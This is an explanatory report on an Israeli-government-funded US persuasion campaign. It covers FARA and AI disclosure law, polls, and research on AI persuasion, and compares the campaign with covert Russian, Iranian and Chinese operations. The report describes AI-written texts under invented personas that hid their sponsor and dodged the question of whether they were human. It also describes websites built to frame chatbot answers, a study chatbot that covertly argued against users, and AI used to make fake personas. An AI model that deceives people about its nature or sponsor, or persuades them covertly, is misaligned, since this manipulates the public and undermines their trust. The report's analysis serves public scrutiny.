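On 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She told the department's FARA staff to focus on civil enforcement, regulations and public guidance. She also disbanded the separate Foreign Influence Task Force, which had worked on covert foreign campaigns. A missing label on a text about Israel bears little resemblance to espionage, so the policy makes prosecution very unlikely.

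The change affected prosecutions. Saul Ewing counted no significant new FARA prosecutions in 2025. The Justice Department cited Bondi's memo when it asked a court to drop foreign-agent charges against Henry Cuellar, a Democratic congressman whom prosecutors had accused of taking bribes from Azerbaijan's government. The court agreed in August 2025, and Trump later pardoned Cuellar on the remaining charges.

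Older cases continued. In November 2025 a judge sentenced the musician Pras Michel to 14 years in prison for his part in a secret lobbying campaign. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the court nobody would bring a FARA case on those facts today, and that the prosecutor disagreed. On 1 May 2026 a Miami jury convicted the former congressman David Rivera of failing to register and conspiring to violate FARA, according to FARA.us, a website run by lawyers in the field.

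Unlike Clock Tower X, these people had concealed their work from the government. The Department of Justice's *Recent Cases* includes closer precedents. Barry Bennett, a consultant with a registered firm, secretly ran a second company that attacked a foreign client's rival. He and an associate, Douglas Watts, agreed to correct the firm's filings and pay fines of $100,000 and $25,000. In another case, the department won a civil judgment in October 2023 against a registered group that had ignored repeated notices about its deficient filings. Registration therefore doesn't protect an agent from enforcement, although neither case involved a missing label on a message to the public.

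The government's position has become less clear since the Bondi memo. In September 2025 Trump ordered the FBI's terrorism task forces to include FARA violations in their work. FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update* describes the order as aimed at nongovernmental organizations and at Americans with close ties to foreign governments or influence networks. As of May 2026, Saul Ewing had seen no prosecutions result from the order. The Justice Department has also read the law broadly when advising people who ask whether they must register. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* describes opinions that narrow important exemptions.

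On 16 September 2026, two months after Vance's complaint, the department warned in a press release that unregistered agents could face civil and criminal penalties. According to Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), this might signal more enforcement. The release mentions foreign governments' use of "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding". "False affiliations" is a fair description of Friends for Peace, but the department addressed its warning to people who fail to register.

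No published report describes any action by the department over the texts. Prosecutors have five years to bring criminal charges, so a later administration could still take a different view of messages sent in January 2026.

### The proposed labeling rule

The January 2025 proposal would be the first change to the FARA regulations since 2007. It would define informational materials and require agents to include in the label the foreign principal's country, the agent's registration number and a note that more information is on the department's website. Websites would need the label on their home and "about" pages and on each post, with a link to the agent's filings.

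These changes would remove much of the doubt about the texts. The default rule would require an easily readable statement at the start of any informational material, however the agent sends it. Clock Tower X could still argue that John's first question was not meant to influence anyone, but the phrase "in any way" is broad.

The proposal would loosen the law in one respect, by no longer requiring people to register if they only promote tourism and do so openly. That could exempt campaigns like the "Visit Israel" advertisements on Ted Cruz's podcast. The department reasons that the audience can tell which country benefits from such an advertisement, but listeners may not realize that the country's government paid for it.

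The public had until 3 March 2025 to comment. In September 2025 the department withdrew more than 50 other regulatory plans but kept this one. It returned to the subject in August 2026, less than a week after Todd Blanche took office as attorney general. According to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026), the department was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of the proposals. The department also promised to clarify the labeling of digital media.

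It gave no date, as FARA.us' *Final Rules (Finally)?* (2026) also noted. FARA.us had not reported a final rule by late November, so the old regulations applied throughout the seven months of payments under Clock Tower X's June agreement.

### Foreign money in elections

Federal law prohibits foreign nationals, including governments, from spending money in connection with federal, state or local elections. A disclosure label doesn't make such spending legal. Whether the ban applies depends largely on whether the message concerns a candidate.

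The leading case is *Bluman v. FEC*, which a panel of federal judges decided in 2011 and the Supreme Court affirmed the next year. The panel upheld the ban but read it narrowly, so that it bars foreigners from paying for messages that expressly urge people to vote for or against a candidate but leaves them free to speak about issues. A related ban covers some advertisements that merely name a federal candidate shortly before an election, but only on broadcast, cable or satellite.

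None of the documented texts mentions a candidate. The senders asked about Israel, Gaza and Iran, which count as political issues even when candidates disagree about them. It would have been illegal to use Israel's money for a Friends for Peace text telling people how to vote in Michigan's Senate race.

The same test applies to Vance's complaint. Paid posts attacking his Iran policy would not break the ban just because he might run for president. The ban would cover paid posts telling Kentuckians to vote against Thomas Massie. American citizens on Convergence Media's staff may work for Israel and a candidate at the same time, as long as Israel doesn't pay for or direct the work for the candidate.

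### Automated texts and AI voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires callers to get a person's consent before calling their cellphone with an autodialer or an artificial or recorded voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) treats texts as calls. Unlike FARA, the law lets recipients sue for at least $500 per call. A million unlawful texts could cost the sender $500 million, far more than Israel's contract with Clock Tower X.

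In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the definition of an autodialer to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. Software that texts people from an existing list usually falls outside that definition, even if no human is involved. Bedor, who suspected that a person was pressing "send" to avoid stricter rules, may therefore have overestimated how much the law depends on whether a person sends the texts.

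How SparkFire got its phone numbers matters more. If it bought lists from data brokers, the autodialer rule probably doesn't apply. If it generated numbers at random, the rule could apply to its messages to anyone who hadn't consented. The first message to Jessica didn't use her name, which is compatible with either method.

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the same law, after New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. If Friends for Peace had called people using an AI-generated voice for "John", it would generally have needed their consent. The rule didn't cover John's AI-written messages because they contained no audio. A federal appeals court held in *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023) that this part of the law doesn't cover ordinary text messages.

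The national Do Not Call rules don't help either. They restrict attempts to sell things, and John was selling nothing.

Two federal proposals address AI in texts more directly. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring companies that seek consent for autodialed texts to disclose that the messages may include AI-generated content. The proposal relies on the same definition of an autodialer, so it might not have covered SparkFire. The QUIET Act, a bill that Representative Eric Sorensen introduced in February 2025, would require a notice at the start of automated calls and texts in which AI imitates a human. It exempts systems that need substantial human intervention, so SparkFire's statement that its staff "interact directly with recipients" would be relevant to whether the bill applied to its texts.

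### State laws on bots and political AI

California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity. But the law applies only when the user of the bot is trying to sell something or influence a vote in an election, and changing someone's opinion of Israel is neither. It is also limited to bots on websites, apps and social networks, which probably excludes ordinary texts. And it defines a bot as an account that runs with little or no human involvement, so SparkFire could also argue that people were too involved in the texting for the law to apply.

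A California bill from 2025, AB 410, would close the largest of these gaps. It would require bots, whatever their purpose, to identify themselves at first contact and answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. Emma did not answer when Bedor, a Californian, asked whether she was human.

Since January 2026, California has also required operators of "companion" chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are AI if a reasonable person might think they were human. The law is meant for products that meet people's social needs over time. Although John offered Jessica a "listening ear", a court would have to read the law very broadly to apply it to a three-day argument about Israel.

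Utah and Maine require some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI. Those laws concern trade, so they don't cover political persuasion.

More than half the states regulate AI in election messages, mostly because of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. Florida, for example, requires a disclaimer on certain political advertisements that use AI to show a real person doing something that never happened. John's texts didn't depict anyone or mention a candidate.

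The First Amendment limits how much further states can go. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI election content because it restricted too much protected speech. Laws that require a label are more likely to survive a court challenge than laws that ban content. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987) the Supreme Court allowed the government to keep classifying foreign films as "political propaganda" under FARA, partly because people could still show and watch them.

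Several states have also adopted their own versions of FARA, which the law firm Saul Ewing thinks could compensate for weaker federal enforcement. These laws may not cover Israel's contractors. Nebraska's 2025 law, for instance, applies to agents of designated adversaries such as China and Iran.

### Who sees the label

FARA is also the main source of disclosure for the rest of the campaign. A person can become an agent by doing political work at a foreign principal's "request", even if the principal doesn't control them. An influencer who posts about the war because Israel's contractor asked and paid for it would normally have to register and label the post, but someone who returns from a free trip and praises Israel without being asked may not have to. The duty depends on what the contractor requested, so the missing details of the influencer contracts are important.

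Chatbots are the largest gap. The company that runs a chatbot isn't Israel's agent and has no duty to label an answer that draws on Allyvia. Clock Tower X doesn't write the answer or choose the chatbot's sources, and it can't attach a statement to text that another company's software produces. One could still argue that the firm "causes" the answer, since its contract calls for "framing results" in chatbot conversations. The proposed rule doesn't mention chatbots. It would put a fuller label on each web page, but a chatbot could omit that label from its answer.

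| Channel | Label that FARA requires | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Text message | In the text, at least once the sender argues for Israel | Few recipients; one documented conversation acknowledged Israel's support |
| Website | At the beginning of the page | Visitors who scroll to the foot of the page, where the sites display it |
| Advertisement | At the beginning, including in videos | Unknown for Salem's advertisements; at least one Allies for Peace video has it at the end |
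| Influencer post | In the post, if the influencer is acting as Israel's agent | Nobody, as far as Responsible Statecraft could find for the Esther Project |
| Chatbot answer | None in the answer, only on the page it draws on | Users who open the source and find the label, or whose chatbot mentions it |

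## Whether the campaign changed opinion

No published evidence shows that the campaign improved Americans' opinion of Israel. Support for Israel kept falling during the campaign, but polls can't separate the campaign's effect from the effects of the wars in Gaza and Iran. In experiments, a conversation with an AI often shifts participants' views, but few people answer a text from a stranger, and most of the shift fades within months.

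### The polls

Pew Research Center's *Negative views of Israel, Netanyahu continue to rise among Americans* covers a survey of 3,507 US adults from 23 to 29 March 2026, about a month into the war with Iran. Sixty percent had a very or somewhat unfavorable opinion of Israel, and 37 percent had a favorable one.

| Unfavorable opinion of Israel | Spring 2022 | Spring 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
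| All adults | 42% | 53% | 60% |
| All adults, "very" unfavorable only | 10% | 19% | 28% |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 53% | 69% | 80% |
| Republicans and people who lean Republican, aged 18 to 49 | – | 50% | 57% |

Large majorities of older Republicans still view Israel positively, as do 65 percent of white evangelical Protestants. Parscale's campaign therefore targeted the part of the Republican coalition where Israel had the most support to regain.

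In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported on a newer Pew survey of 12,574 adults. Sixty-two percent had an unfavorable opinion of Israel's government, and 42 percent had an unfavorable opinion of the Israeli people, up from 25 percent in 2022. Pew asked about Israel itself in a separate question, so the 62 percent is not a two-point rise since March. Pew did the interviews from 4 to 17 May, so this survey also doesn't measure how opinion changed after the Journal's article in July.

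### Why falling support doesn't prove failure

Pew's surveys don't show whether the campaign changed opinion, because they can't measure what opinion would have been without it. Pew found that 60 percent of Americans viewed Israel unfavorably. Without the campaign, the figure might have been 62 percent, in which case the campaign helped Israel by two points, or 58 percent, in which case it backfired. Axios nevertheless presented the 60 percent as a "reality check" on the campaign, and the Israeli official who complained to Time magazine reasoned in much the same way.

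The survey dates also don't match the campaign's well. Clock Tower X signed its contract in September 2025, months after Pew's spring 2025 survey, so some of the seven-point rise probably came before the work began. The texts started only in November. About two-thirds of the contract's value was for April to October 2026, after the March 2026 survey ended.

Jewish Insider's *Israel at new low in favorability* (2026) attributes the loss of support to the war with Iran. That is plausible, since the share with an unfavorable view of Israel rose seven points in a year, after rising 11 points over the previous three years. But Pew had last asked the question a year earlier, so its survey can't show how much of the change came after the first strikes. Anger over Gaza could explain some of it.

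Among Republicans under 50, the campaign's main target, unfavorable opinion of Israel rose by seven points, the same as among all adults. A campaign with a large effect should have slowed the decline in this group. The comparison is only weak evidence against a large effect, however, because conservatives were arguing among themselves about Israel and the war, and support among young Republicans might have fallen further without the campaign.

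None of these polls could detect a small effect. Even a perfectly random sample of 3,507 people has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If the campaign had won over a million Americans, the national figure would have moved by less than half a point.

### The campaign's own measures

The contract's target of 50 million impressions a month measures only how often the campaign's content was shown. Its other measure, "sentiment movement", concerns opinion, but the known terms don't define it. Companies commonly measure sentiment by using software to sort posts and comments into positive and negative. The result can change because people changed their minds, different people were posting, or the news was different. Sentiment about Israel might have improved after the April ceasefire with Iran regardless of what Parscale's firm did, and without a comparison group, the firm could credit its campaign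 with that improvement.

SparkFire claims a 45 percent conversion rate, the only performance figure that any of the contractors is known to have advertised for conversations like these. The figure describes SparkFire's messaging in general rather than its work for Israel, and SparkFire does not define "conversion." In marketing, the word means whatever step the client wants people to take, such as replying, clicking a link, signing up or donating. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet took the figure to suggest that almost half of the recipients were persuaded, but people could take any of those steps without changing their minds.

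The 45 percent is very unlikely to be a share of everyone who received a text, because far fewer people reply to similar campaigns. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes an AI assistant that texted more than 1.1 million voters in support of a liberal judge. Just over 10,000 answered, or about 1 percent. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which runs similar campaigns, told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. His two sets of figures could both be right if the company texted many people more than once.

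SparkFire therefore probably calculated its rate among people who replied, or an even smaller group, such as people who finished a conversation. Those people differ from the rest of the list. Some already agreed with the sender, and others may have agreed out of politeness or to end the exchange. SparkFire has published no results from a control group of similar people who didn't have the conversation, so nobody can tell how many of the "converted" would have given the same answer anyway.

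### How 45 percent can become a tenth of a percent

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A conversion rate among people who reply covers only the second step. The example below includes both steps and uses only assumed numbers, although the reply rate is close to the one in Wisconsin.

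| Step | Assumption | People | Share of everyone texted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | – | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Reply | 1% of recipients | 10,000 | 1% |
| Favor Israel at the end ("converted") | 45% of those who reply | 4,500 | 0.45% |
| Would have favored Israel anyway | 35% of those who reply | 3,500 | 0.35% |
| Favor Israel because of the conversation | The difference | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Still do so several months later | 14% of the 1,000 | 140 | 0.014% |

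SparkFire could truthfully advertise a 45 percent conversion rate here, though the texts would have changed the opinion of one recipient in a thousand.

Under more generous assumptions, where 10 percent of people reply and none of the converted would have favored Israel otherwise, the texts win over 45,000 people in a million, or 4.5 percent. That would be an unusually large effect for a text campaign.

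The cost per person persuaded varies just as widely. If SparkFire texted five million people for the $6.5 million it had received by mid-May, each person won over cost $1,300 under the first set of assumptions and about $29 under the second. The reply rate and results from a control group would narrow this range a lot, but neither is public.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders. The study, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, included four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

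In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for the position, or to a chat with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. Participants then rated their agreement again.

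| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the nonpolitical chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI therefore shifted average agreement by about 13 points. Many participants moved a little without changing sides, so this doesn't mean that 13 percent of people changed their minds. But among people who had opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI. SparkFire's figure of 45 percent is thus believable for people who complete a conversation. The human persuaders, including the ordinary people, also won over 24 to 34 percent of opponents, so a conversion rate means little without a comparison.

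The AI's advantage came from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

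Friends for Peace lost much of this advantage by using text messages, which are usually short. The restricted AI, which still shifted agreement by nearly 10 points, is a better guide to what the campaign could achieve. The campaign's sympathetic manner may not have helped much either. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or reflective listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

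When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14 percent of its original size, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 percent of the AI's persuasive effect remained after one month. It also found that a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same AI, which gives a campaign a reason to pay for chats rather than simple mass texts.

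Persuasiveness also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Nobody has identified the model behind Friends for Peace, so its place in that range is unknown.

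### Persuasion that people don't choose

All of these studies recruited people who had agreed to take part. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

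The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because in normal use nobody has to read a chatbot's argument to the end.

Friends for Peace falls between the two treatments. The sender raised Israel in the first message and argued for it openly, as in the 21-point conversation. But the texts concealed who was paying for them and, in at least some cases, that software was writing them. The 21-point result also applies only to people who had the conversation, whereas recipients could ignore the texts.

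The covert treatment is closer to the campaign's websites, which reach people through chatbots' answers. But the experimental chatbot was instructed to persuade, while ChatGPT or Perplexity would only use one of Israel's pages among other sources. The 1-point result therefore suggests that the websites had only a small effect on opinion, even if chatbots cited them fairly often.

### How a stranger's text differs

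Participants in the Oxford experiments had signed up for a study and earned about £12 an hour, while the texts went to unpaid people who had not signed up and could stop replying at any point. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a 14-minute exchange is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. By Santalucia's figures, only 0.5 to 2 percent of the people a campaign texts exchange ten or more messages, roughly the length of the conversations in the experiments.

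Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a summary of an August 2026 feature in *Science*, mentions a similar obstacle: only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. That 0.9 percent is almost the same as the reply rate in Wisconsin, though the two figures measure different things.

Opinions about Israel may also be harder to change than those tested in the experiments. The experiments used policy questions on which many people have no firm view, while Americans had been watching news from Gaza for more than two years by the time the texts began. But Velez and colleagues found that one open conversation changed participants' views on economic policy a lot, even though people may have their own interests to defend on that subject too. No published experiment has tested AI-written texts about Israel, so any estimate of how much the subject matters is a guess.

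Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's strong results in persuasion studies have not translated into persuasion in the real world. The lack of evidence that Israel's campaign changed opinion is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the people who hold the data haven't published it.

### Research on political texts

The best field evidence on texting concerns voting. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment with about 7.1 million people during the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers worked with Vote.org, a nonprofit that registers voters, and randomly chose who would get a text. They measured turnout from official voter files instead of asking people whether they had voted.

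The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per thousand people. But messages that only urged people to vote early changed when they voted and did not change turnout.

The study's messages were reminders rather than AI conversations, so its result doesn't translate directly to this campaign. Getting people to rethink a foreign war by text is probably harder than getting them to vote, which many already intend to do, although a two-way exchange gives the sender more chances to persuade them. The study is still a useful comparison because it counted everyone on the list, including people who deleted the message unread.

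### Learning who is behind the message

Hiding the AI may not have helped the campaign. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded than those who thought they were talking to a person. Many believed an AI had no real opinion to change, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

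Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports similar results for political messages. People were more open to the opposing side and more willing to share its arguments when they thought an AI had written them.

If the same is true of texts about Israel, "Emma" might have been more persuasive as an acknowledged chatbot, but fewer people might have replied. Beth Surdut objected to talking to an AI even for a cause she believed in. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach: Persuasion and AI Penalties in the US and UK* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) addresses this kind of objection with an experiment that asked people to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them to change their opinion.

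A reader may regard a chatbot as neutral, but would have more reason to be wary on learning that a foreign government is paying, because Israel has an obvious interest in what Americans think of it. Psychologists have long studied forewarning, in which people learn in advance that someone intends to persuade them and can prepare objections. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) draws on that research and finds that a small amount of teaching about AI offers some protection. A label naming Israel in the first text would probably have a similar effect on people who were already doubtful, and could reassure a few who were sympathetic.

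People who discover the sponsor afterward may react more strongly than people who knew from the start. A recipient might soften toward Israel during the chat, be counted as a success in SparkFire's conversion rate, and then turn against Israel after reading the Journal's article.

### A test that would settle it

A randomized experiment could measure the effect of the texts. The simplest version would be to text only a random half of a list of phone numbers and later survey both halves. The comparison would have to include everyone on the list, whether or not they replied.

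If the texts change the opinion of one recipient in a thousand, as in the example above, researchers would need close to four million completed interviews in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The turnout study could find a small effect because voter files recorded the behavior of millions of people at almost no cost, but there is no such file for opinions of Israel.

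A better design would randomize later:

1. Researchers survey a large group of people who agree to take part in studies of messages, without telling them which messages are part of the research.
2. Everyone gets the same opening text.
3. Software randomly assigns each person who replies to a conversation about Israel or to one about an unrelated subject.
4. A separate polling organization asks everyone who replied for their opinion of Israel a week later and again after six months, using Pew's wording.
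5. The researchers multiply the difference between the two groups by the share of recipients who replied.

Everyone in both groups would have answered the same text, so the groups would contain the same kinds of people. About 400 interviews in each group would be enough to detect a 10-point effect, and about 1,600 in each would be enough to detect a 5-point effect. If 1 percent of recipients replied, a million texts would produce 10,000 replies, so even the larger test would be feasible if a third of those people answered the survey. Researchers would have to measure the reply rate among ordinary recipients, since people who join studies are probably more willing to answer.

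Other groups could have the conversation with a label naming Israel as the sponsor, a disclosure that AI is involved, or both. The researchers could then tell everyone who the sponsor was and survey them again to see whether finding out caused a backlash.

The survey should also measure actions, such as signing a petition or writing to a member of Congress. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), another study led by Hackenburg, found sizable effects on political behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that effects on attitudes and behavior can be unrelated, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

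Outside researchers could run this test without Israel's cooperation. So could the American candidates who used AI texting in the 2026 midterms, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that their number was growing. Their results would show what effect such texts can have, but judging what Friends for Peace did would require SparkFire's records: how many people it texted and how it chose them, how many replied or asked it to stop, the transcripts, and the instructions to the model.

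Some useful data may already exist, since Portman Road Strategies did polling under the contract and SparkFire stores its conversations. If SparkFire texted its list in random order, a poll taken partway through could compare people who had received a text with people who had not yet received one. If it started with the people it thought easiest to persuade, that comparison would make the campaign look more effective than it was.

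## How it compares with other governments' campaigns

Other governments also use AI to influence Americans, but the best-documented recent cases relied on fake accounts whose operators hid who they worked for. Governments that hire registered agents often use them to lobby officials. Clock Tower X's campaign had elements of both, since the firm registered and filed its contracts but the texts reached the public under invented names.

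### Israel's earlier campaign through Stoic

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran hundreds of fake accounts posing as Americans on X, Facebook and Instagram. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the work and allocated about $2 million to it. The report was based on documents and information from four Israeli officials, according to a copy of the article on Portside. Common Dreams' *Israeli Government Funded Covert Influence Campaign Targeting US Lawmakers* reports that the accounts mostly tried to influence Democratic members of Congress, especially Black members.

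*A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* (Huo, 2024) reports that FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog group, traced five websites to Stoic. The sites shared an IP address, and their public source code mentioned Stoic's internet domain and a user with a name like that of one of its founders. One site labeled American universities "safe" or "unsafe" for Jewish students. Another was about the historic slave trade in East Africa, where some slavers were Muslims. Miriyam Aouragh, an anthropologist, told Huo that the campaigns aimed to divide Black Americans from Palestinians.

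Stoic used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments and to invent people of a given age, gender and location. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) describes careless work. Accounts replied to the operation's own posts, sometimes using identical profile pictures, and a comment about Qatar "buying up" America appeared under a post about Trump's taste in music. Some of the output praised an Israeli trade union federation or criticized India's ruling party, so Stoic may have been working for other clients too. OpenAI found little if any engagement from real people. It rated the operation 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

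Meta removed over 500 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts, according to DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024). Silicon UK's *Meta Finds Facebook Propaganda Network Using Generative AI* reported that they had only about 500 followers on Facebook and 2,000 on Instagram. Meta also banned Stoic and ordered it to stop, but some of the activity may have continued, since the Times found the campaign still active on X in June. In December, DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) identified more than fifty other accounts that appeared to have some connection to the network.

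Amichai Chikli, the minister of diaspora affairs, denied the reports and accused FakeReporter of slandering Israel and its soldiers. The evidence that Stoic ran the accounts is very strong, because Meta, OpenAI and FakeReporter all linked the activity to the company. The evidence that the ministry paid, which comes from journalists' documents and unnamed officials, is still considerable, and Chikli's denial didn't explain it. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, called for an Israeli investigation in response to the report.

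Parscale's contract is worth about 23 times what the ministry reportedly set aside for Stoic. Hiring a registered agent for this kind of work was also a change for Israel. According to the Quincy Institute, a leaked 2018 legal memo warned that complying with FARA would damage the reputations of American groups that took Israeli money and direction. Registration made the later campaign much easier to investigate because reporters could read Clock Tower X's contract. The researchers who exposed Stoic had to search for clues in website code.

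### Russian, Iranian and Chinese operations

The International Burke Institute, part of a recent Russian operation, resembles the Hanover Institute, the think tank-style website that Israel funded. The Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration appeared under the name of an Australian food scientist.

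ChatGPT didn't write those articles. The operators, who were very likely in Russia, used it mainly for social media posts promoting the institute, and told it to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) adds that the network used AI to make photos and videos of analysts and journalists who didn't exist. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts, and Meta removed 24 accounts and pages with a combined following of about 400. The operation's Telegram channels had more followers, with 10,000 to 20,000 each. Neither company identified who paid for the operation.

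The Burke Institute was more deceptive than Hanover. It listed real scholars who had never heard of it, while Hanover named no experts and carried a label that mentioned the Israeli Government Advertising Agency.

An Iranian network attracted far more followers on Meta's platforms with simpler material. Its operators posed as American students, activists and graphic designers, and ran Instagram meme pages that criticized Republicans and commented on immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Some of the content was AI-generated. Meta removed 35 accounts. About 79,400 accounts had followed at least one of the network's Instagram pages. According to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), the operators also tried and failed to arrange collaborations with politicians and news outlets. Meta called the network's reach "moderate" and shared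 information about it with US law enforcement.

That following was almost 95 times the 839 subscribers of Clock Tower X's YouTube channel, Allies for Peace. The comparison leaves out the millions of texts, and followers don't necessarily pay attention. The Record reported that another Iranian network had about 41,000 Instagram followers but little engagement from real people. Still, the Iranian meme pages show that a campaign can build an audience without a contract the size of Parscale's.

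OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people who likely worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to make comments and comic strips blaming AI data centers for higher electricity bills. Accounts that were likely fake posted these on X, often with links to real news stories. OpenAI banned the operators and found almost no engagement with their posts.

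OpenAI has an interest in this story because it needs data centers. It acknowledges that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had, so the posts are not evidence that China created the opposition to data centers.

| Campaign | Who paid, and known cost | Was the sponsor public? | What AI did | Main audience | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X, 2025–26 | Israel, through Havas; about $46.5 million agreed | Yes in filings and on websites; rarely in texts | Wrote text messages; chatbots were also a target | Conservatives and young Americans | No known enforcement |
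| Stoic, 2023–24 | Israel's Diaspora Affairs Ministry, according to the Times; about $2 million | No | Wrote articles, comments and personas | Democratic lawmakers and young progressives | Meta and OpenAI bans; some accounts may have survived on X |
| Burke Institute, 2025–26 | Unknown; $6,400 in ads on Meta's platforms | No | Wrote posts and created fake experts | Western countries, especially France | Meta and OpenAI bans; the website stayed online |
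| Iranian meme pages, 2026 | Unknown | No | Made some of the memes and other content | Americans | Meta removed the accounts |
| Data center posts, 2026 | Probably Chinese provincial governments; cost unknown | No | Wrote comments, made images and helped automate accounts | Americans | OpenAI banned the operators |

The dates for the last two are when the companies reported them. The costs aren't directly comparable either, because advertising is only part of an operation's spending, and nobody has published the wages or other expenses of the Russian, Iranian and Chinese operators.

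Hiring a company can also help a government deny involvement, as CyberScoop noted in its coverage of Stoic. Meta's 2026 report describes another Israeli influence-for-hire network, which mass-produced comments with AI and used a few of its accounts to target New York's mayoral campaign. Meta thinks the network had several clients but doesn't name them, so the network's location is not evidence that Israel's government was one of them.

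### Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the spending ranking

Qatar and Saudi Arabia have large lobbies of registered agents. The Quincy Institute found that Qatar's lobbyists were better than any other country's at getting in-person meetings with officials. Agents representing Qatari interests gave $4.1 million to American election campaigns between 2023 and 2025. Saudi Arabia is a client of Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump. Sludge's *Foreign Interests Are Paying Millions to a Trump-Linked Lobbying Firm* (2026) puts the firm's fees for representing foreign governments at $1 million to $2 million a year.

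Such lobbies can survive a scandal. More than two dozen firms were still registered to represent Saudi Arabia shortly after its agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, according to the Center for International Policy's *Saudi Lobby* (2018).

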